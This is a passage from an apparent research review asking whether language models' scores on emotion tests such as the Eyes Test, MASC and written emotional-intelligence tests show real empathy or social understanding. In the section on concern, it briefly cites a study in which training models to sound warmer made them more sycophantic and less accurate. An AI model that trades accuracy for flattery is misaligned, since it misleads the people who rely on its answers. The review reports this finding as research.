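The test-taker's ability is θ. Each item has a difficulty b, a chance c of being guessed correctly, and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates weaker from stronger test-takers. If a is 1 and c is 0.25, a test-taker 1.3 standard deviations above average (θ = 1.3), about where GPT-4o stands on the Eyes Test, should get an easy item (b = −2) right 97 percent of the time and a hard one (b = 1.5) right 59 percent of the time.

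If the few items GPT-4o regularly misses are also hard for people, its score fits the human scale reasonably well. If it regularly misses items that nearly everyone gets right, no ability value θ describes its performance, and "1.3 standard deviations above average" is misleading. Even a good fit would not prove that it reads eyes the way people do.

Refoua and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind by sorting Gemini's 39 errors on the MASC:

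| Type of error | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Reads too much into a character's mind | 41% | 47% |
| Reads too little into it | 46% | 35% |
| Involves no mental state | 13% | 18% |

The difference was not significant (p = 0.31), but this is weak evidence of similarity. There were only 39 errors, and the test treats them as independent when many are probably the same mistakes repeated in several runs.

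### Do models' scores share a common factor?

If emotion tests measure an ability that some models have more of than others, models that do well on one test should do well on the rest. Researchers can check this with enough different models. Nobody appears to have published this analysis for emotion tests, but several exist for other benchmarks.

Most of these studies find that a single factor explains most of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent, with perhaps two smaller factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 66 percent. *Quantifying construct validity in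 large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the average correlation between that study's benchmarks as 0.73.

Some results don't fit this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a hard knowledge test, though that correlation may be based on as few as five models. *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) finds six factors, but it studied how well training on one task carries over to others.

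A strong general factor may reflect the sample more than the models' abilities. In a group of toddlers and adults, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Test scores can correlate for a similar reason in a sample that mixes small, old models with large, new ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that tests correlate when their items vary enough in difficulty to spread out the population. Sühr and colleagues suspect that the general factor may just reflect model size and the amount of training data.

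This makes a correlation between two emotion tests hard to interpret. Suppose each correlates at 0.8 with general capability. They would then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, even if they had nothing else in common. If the actual correlation were 0.75, the part not explained by general capability would be:

(0.75 − 0.64) / √((1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.64)) = 0.31

So a seemingly impressive 0.75 would be only modest evidence of a separate ability to recognise emotions.

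*AGC-Bench* (2026) shows how researchers could look for such an ability. It reports a creativity factor across 83 models that remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The factor also remained without the largest area of creative tasks and in random subsets of 60 models. An emotion factor would need to pass similar checks. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that reasoning scores should not correlate with social intelligence. That seems too demanding, because nearly all benchmarks correlate with one another.

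A common factor also doesn't guarantee that scores predict anything useful. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied both kinds of test to benchmarks of economically valuable work, and their results differed on which benchmarks were valid.

### What a validation study would need

A proper study would need many models. Factor analysis usually needs more than 100 test-takers, and even a simple correlation is imprecise with only a few. With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.2 to 0.7. Variants of the same original model shouldn't count as separate test-takers, so researchers would need models from many developers, including open models. They could run the test several times on each model, but would average those runs into one score.

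The test would need new items, and both the models and a large sample of people would have to take it. Researchers could then estimate α and λ for each item in both groups and drop items that are easier for one group for an irrelevant reason. Lin also recommends writing parallel versions with different wording and choosing the unit of analysis before collecting data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, includes a similar checklist for designing new ones.

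Researchers would need to measure each ability in several ways. Models could name emotions from faces, with and without answer options, and from voices and film scenes. They could also do picture tasks that don't involve emotions, such as counting objects. If the tests measure emotion recognition, a model's score on faces should correlate more strongly with its score on voices than with its score on counting. If the face score correlated more strongly with the counting score, the face test would mainly be measuring how well models process pictures.

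The study would also need something outside the tests to predict. Models could watch recorded video calls between customers and support staff and say when the customer became frustrated, and their answers could be compared with the customers' own reports after the call. The study would then need to check whether Eyes Test scores predicted the models' success better than scores on a general benchmark, such as a mathematics test. If they did not, a high Eyes Test score would be a sign of a generally capable model rather than one that is particularly good with emotions.

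## Do high scores show empathy or social understanding?

Whether high scores show empathy or social understanding depends partly on what those words mean. People use "empathy" for at least five abilities, and a model could have some of them without the others.

### Five things that people call empathy

Suppose Ruth opens a letter in the hallway of her building and her face falls. A neighbour who sees this could respond in several ways:

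| Ability | What the neighbour does | Human tests in this report that sample it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the expression | Sees that Ruth looks upset | Eyes Test, Multiracial Eyes Test, NimStim, part of the MASC |
| Inferring the cause | Guesses that she didn't get the job she applied for | Part of the MASC |
| Predicting what she will do | Expects her to cancel dinner tonight | None directly, though the MASC asks what characters intend |
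| Sharing the feeling | Feels low too | None |
| Responding with concern | Asks whether she would like company | None |

These abilities often go together in people, but they don't have to. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who reads an opponent well to take their money. A neighbour who works out that Ruth feels low shows cognitive empathy, and one who comes to feel low too shows affective empathy. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, adds caring as a third part of empathy.

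Research on models often blurs these distinctions. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) defines cognitive empathy as the ability to generate appropriate responses, which is closer to the last row of the table than to the first three. *SONIC-O1* (2026) rates the empathy of models' video summaries by counting emotional and prosocial words, so a model could score higher by using more of those words.

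Researchers also differ in how much they claim. Strachan and colleagues titled their paper *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, although the Eyes Test only asks test-takers to label expressions. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, a study on Microsoft's website, claims only that people see empathy in the responses.

### From a score to a conclusion

The argument from a test score to social understanding has three premises:

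1. The test measures social understanding in people.
2. The model scores as high as people, or higher.
3. The score means the same for the model as it does for people.

If all three are true, the model has at least as much social understanding as the people it was compared with.

The best-supported claim is that models score as high as people. GPT-4o did so on both Eyes Tests and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on the MASC. Three of the five models in the portrait study described by Francisco de Vitoria University came close to the human pattern. Contamination or the answer options could still have raised some of those scores.

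The Eyes Test is a doubtful measure of social understanding in people, because its scores reflect expression recognition and vocabulary at least as clearly as theory of mind. The MASC is more likely to measure social understanding, because its questions are about a story.

Nobody has shown that the scores mean the same thing for models as for people, and some evidence suggests they don't. GPT-4o scores below chance on upside-down faces in the Multiracial Eyes Test. It also often can't tell which object someone is looking at, a task people find easy.

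The argument therefore doesn't establish that a model understands people well. The model still might, even if these tests are a poor way to find out. An argument for empathy would also need the premise that social understanding is enough for empathy. The poker player is a counterexample to that premise unless "empathy" means only cognitive empathy.

### Emotional intelligence in writing

Written tests cover more of the five abilities than pictures of eyes do. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five written tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 percent, while the people in the original validation studies averaged 56 percent.

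The guessing column below shows what a test-taker would score by choosing at random.

| Test | Task | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Say what someone in a short scenario most likely feels, or what caused the feeling | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 25% | 52% | 78% |
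| GECo Regulation | Say what you would think in a stressful situation at work | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Say what you would do about another person's emotion at work | 20% | 45% | 75% |

People score close to chance on GECo Regulation. Each item lists two helpful and two unhelpful thoughts, and test-takers choose two, getting half a point for each helpful one. In one item, a boss complains that you neglected your other projects while finishing an important one. Many people would probably think that the boss is always unfair, and they lose points if they answer honestly. A model has no boss and no habits at work, so it can only answer by predicting what a sensible person would think.

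GECo Management also asks people what they would most likely do. The models led by 30 points on each of these two tests, but by 18 points on each of the two that ask what somebody else feels. Part of the overall lead may therefore exist because people honestly reported what they would do, while the models picked the best answer.

An 18-point lead is still large, and it is unlikely to come only from memorised answers. The models scored highest on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright, while the full STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends items are available online. But the answer keys come from experts and from psychological theories of emotion and conflict. A high score shows that a model knows what those theories recommend, not that it would notice when a real colleague is upset.

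Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people took them alongside the originals. The old and new versions were equally difficult on average, but some individual tests differed widely. People scored 93 percent on ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM and 69 percent on the original. On GEMOK-Blends, they scored 47 percent on ChatGPT-4's version and 68 percent on the original. ChatGPT-4 could write plausible emotional situations, but it was poor at judging how hard people would find them.

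The researchers conclude that ChatGPT-4 "at least fulfills the aspect of cognitive empathy", meaning that its answers are consistent with accurate reasoning about emotions. They say the results don't address affective empathy. Their reading of the scores is reasonable if "cognitive empathy" means knowledge about emotions in written situations. They also suggest that such models may be strong candidates for artificial general intelligence, but five multiple-choice tests are far from enough to support that.

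Knowledge from text doesn't carry over fully to pictures and sound. In *EmotionHallucer* (2025), models did best on written questions about emotion, worse on images, and worst on audio and video.

### Social features in film scenes

*GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of social judgements, using 234 short clips, mostly from Hollywood films, and 468 still images from the same clips. Ten people rated how strongly each of 138 features was present, from lying down and crying to being compliant or morally righteous. The analysis covers 136 of the features because people saw no sign of the other two in any clip.

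The published results come from GPT-4.1, a newer model than the GPT-4V named in the paper's title. It couldn't process video directly, so the researchers gave it eight frames from each clip and a transcript of the speech. They averaged its ratings over five rounds.

GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.79 for both images and clips. Pooling all the features inflates that figure somewhat, because a rater who never saw the clips could get a positive correlation just by knowing that talking is more common in films than hitting. The average correlation was 0.74 when Santavirta and colleagues calculated it separately for each feature.

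One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.59 for images and 0.66 for clips, so GPT-4.1 predicted the average rating better than a typical individual did. The average ratings of groups of five people correlated with each other at 0.75 for images and 0.81 for clips. Even this comparison gives GPT-4.1 an advantage, because the researchers compared each group with only five other people but compared GPT-4.1 with the more stable average of ten. By the usual formula, the average of five people would correlate with a ten-person average at about 0.80 for images and 0.85 for clips.

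The results are good evidence that the model can describe social scenes roughly as people do, though it has trouble with some behaviours. For clips, the correlation was 0.93 for crying but only 0.27 for ignoring someone. Tears are visible in a single frame, but you can only see that one person is ignoring another by following how the two behave towards each other.

Performance had also improved quickly. In the 2024 preprint, Santavirta and colleagues used older versions of GPT-4 and found average correlations of 0.61 for images and 0.53 for clips. Some of the gain on clips may come from giving the newer model more frames, since the older model received only two or four.

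### Three seconds of social life

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. The study tested more than 350 models on three-second videos of people, some of whom were interacting. At least ten people had rated each video on questions such as whether the people in it were communicating or acting together.

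The researchers ran each video through a model without asking it any questions and recorded its internal activity. They used 200 videos to fit a formula that predicted the human ratings from that activity, then tested the formula on 50 other videos. The activity of image and video models predicted ratings of physical features, such as the size of the scene, well, but predicted ratings of social features poorly.

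Language models did better on the social ratings, but they were given captions written by people rather than the videos themselves. Someone who writes that two friends are arguing has already interpreted the scene, so the language models' success depended partly on human social perception.

Leyla Isik, who led the research, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions* that AI needs to recognise what people are doing and that "these systems can't right now". The study supports this for the models it tested. Nearly all were image models, only eight were video models, and the language models included GPT-2 and versions of BERT, which date from 2018 and 2019. None was a vision-language model that answers questions in conversation, so we can't infer from the results how GPT-4o or its successors would do.

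This therefore doesn't directly conflict with the film study. GPT-4.1 combines vision with language and had a transcript of the speech, and the researchers asked it for its judgement. But the studies found the same weakness in judging how people in a scene relate to each other. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) proposes that people judge interactions partly from where bodies are in space and which way they face, and that most vision models lack this information. Lacking it would also fit with models' trouble following a gaze.

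Newer models still have difficulty with emotion in video. In *E³mo-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered 70 percent of questions about the emotions expressed in single videos. On questions about pairs of videos, the best model got 55 percent right.

### Asking the person who had the feeling

In nearly all of these studies, a model's answer counts as correct if it agrees with observers, experts or a theory. *Empathic accuracy* studies instead compare answers with the report of the person who had the feeling.

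*The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* describes the standard procedure. Researchers record two people in conversation, then each watches the recording alone and writes down what they were thinking and feeling at certain moments. Each also guesses what the other person wrote for those moments, and independent raters score how closely the guesses match. Some researchers now prefer the term "inferential accuracy", because a person can read others accurately without being kind to them.

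When people report their feelings as numbers, researchers can separate errors in a model's average estimate from failures to track changes. Suppose Ruth rates her sadness at three moments as 2, 4 and 6 out of 10, and a model estimates 4, 6 and 8. The model tracks every change but overestimates her sadness by 2 points each time. A model that answered 4 every time would get her average right but miss every change.

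Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, compared how accurately GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 127 students judged emotions from people's stories about emotional events in their own lives. The models received only transcripts. Some students read the same transcripts, while others watched the original videos and could also use faces, gestures and tone of voice. The models were at least as accurate as the students for both positive and negative emotions.

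This is some of the best evidence that models can infer what people feel, rather than only what observers think they feel. It is also evidence that words alone can carry much of the information, which makes the task easier for a language model, especially if the speakers named their emotions in their stories.

*Reading Between the Lines* was worded more cautiously by the time it was published. The preprint asks whether models "demonstrate empathic accuracy". The journal abstract says models show "accuracy in emotional-appraisal" and uses "empathic accuracy" to describe the students, although that phrase remains in the title.

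No published study appears to have tested a vision-language model's empathic accuracy using the videos themselves. As with the MASC, separate runs with the full video, the silent video and the transcript would show how much of a model's accuracy came from faces. The silent version would be the closest to a fair test of the skill the Eyes Test is supposed to measure.

People's own reports are a better standard for felt emotion than observers' votes, but they aren't perfect. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) compares speakers' ratings of their own emotions with observers' ratings in two collections of recordings, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. In one collection, speakers rated themselves straight after talking, and agreement was 0.30 on how pleasant the emotion was and about zero on how energetic it was. In the other, they rated themselves after watching their own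 recordings, and agreement was 0.78 on pleasantness and 0.56 on energy.

Part of this gap may arise because the ratings in the first collection covered a whole monologue, while observers rated short segments. People who watch themselves on video may also start to judge their feelings from how they look, as an observer would. The standard empathic accuracy procedure has people watch themselves too, so its results may partly reflect perceived emotion.

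The distinction matters because models may be better at predicting how observers judge a person's emotions than what the person feels. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) used 1,200 descriptions of real events, with ratings from the people who had lived through them and from outside readers. It concludes that GPT-4 judges emotions like an average observer. Such a model would do less well when the person felt something unusual.

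### Sharing a feeling and showing concern

On affective empathy questionnaires, test-takers report how strongly other people's feelings affect them. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave language models standard tests of cognitive and affective empathy. The models did well on the cognitive tests but scored significantly lower than people on the affective ones.

The low scores are weak evidence about whether models share people's feelings, and high scores would have been too. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* explains that a model trained on human text can produce sentences about its feelings whether or not it has any. Those sentences would be stronger evidence if they changed when researchers secretly altered the model's internal state, but even that wouldn't prove that the model felt anything.

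Models have scored far above people on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale. But ChatGPT didn't answer questions about its own emotions, so the researchers changed the test to ask about human emotions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The high scores therefore reflect how well ChatGPT describes feelings, not whether it has them.

Researchers usually study concern by asking people to rate written replies, and models do very well. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a 2023 study in which clinicians rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions posted on an online forum as empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of physicians' answers.

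Ratings like these measure how a message comes across, and they also depend on who people think wrote it. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that people in Rubin and colleagues' experiments found identical messages more empathic when they believed a human had written them.

Sounding kind can also conflict with being helpful. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found that training models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.9 points when users also mentioned that they were happy, sad or angry. A friend who became less truthful when you were sad would be showing you less concern, even if they sounded warm.

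But empathic feelings and empathic words don't always go together in people either. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found no relationship between how empathic people said they were and how well they supported someone in a written conversation. 87 percent of people thought they had clearly shown understanding, but the language models that graded them agreed in only 9 percent of cases. If the models graded fairly, people can care about someone and still lack the skill to write supportively.

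### Does empathy require feeling?

On a functional account, a system has cognitive empathy if it reliably works out what people feel and why, and responds appropriately, whatever it is made of and whether or not it feels anything. Schlegel and colleagues similarly argue that, in practical use, a chatbot can help people feel heard "regardless of whether the AI actually 'feels' empathy".

This account has the advantage of being testable. It also sets a higher standard than it may seem, because "reliably" covers unfamiliar people and situations. A model only partly meets this standard if it understands written stories but misses that one person in a film is ignoring another. Critics can object that a system might give all the right answers by imitating what people write, without understanding any of it. A functionalist can reply that if the imitation kept working in entirely new situations,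 it would be hard to distinguish from understanding.

Others think that empathy requires feeling. Anat Perry, a co-author of the empathic accuracy study of transcripts, argued in a 2023 article that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. One reason is that part of the comfort of empathy comes from knowing that your trouble has moved someone. The experiments with identical messages suggest that many people value this, but neither those experiments nor a score on a face test could settle whether a model feels anything.

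Defining empathy as shared feeling may also exclude too much. An experienced nurse may no longer feel every patient's distress but still notice it, take it seriously and stay late to help. Many people would call that empathy, and a definition based on care could include it. Researchers could look for care in a model's behaviour by checking whether it tells an upset user an unwelcome truth, or suggests that a lonely user call a friend when a longer chat would please them more. Doing so consistently would be better evidence of care than warm wording, though some would still say that care without feeling isn't real.

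A third option is to stop asking whether models have empathy and ask narrower questions. Kumar (2025) reports that language models come close to experts in judging how empathic a written conversation is. That result is clear and useful, and it doesn't depend on a definition of empathy. Researchers could ask about each of the five abilities in the same way, stating what information the model gets and who judges its answers. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) already lists separate benchmarks for identifying the causes of emotions and for predicting how emotions will change.

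Narrower questions are easier to answer, but they leave out whether a chatbot cares about its users, which many users want to know. Someone who talks to one every evening after a divorce may wonder about this, and they couldn't find out from accuracy figures for five separate abilities.
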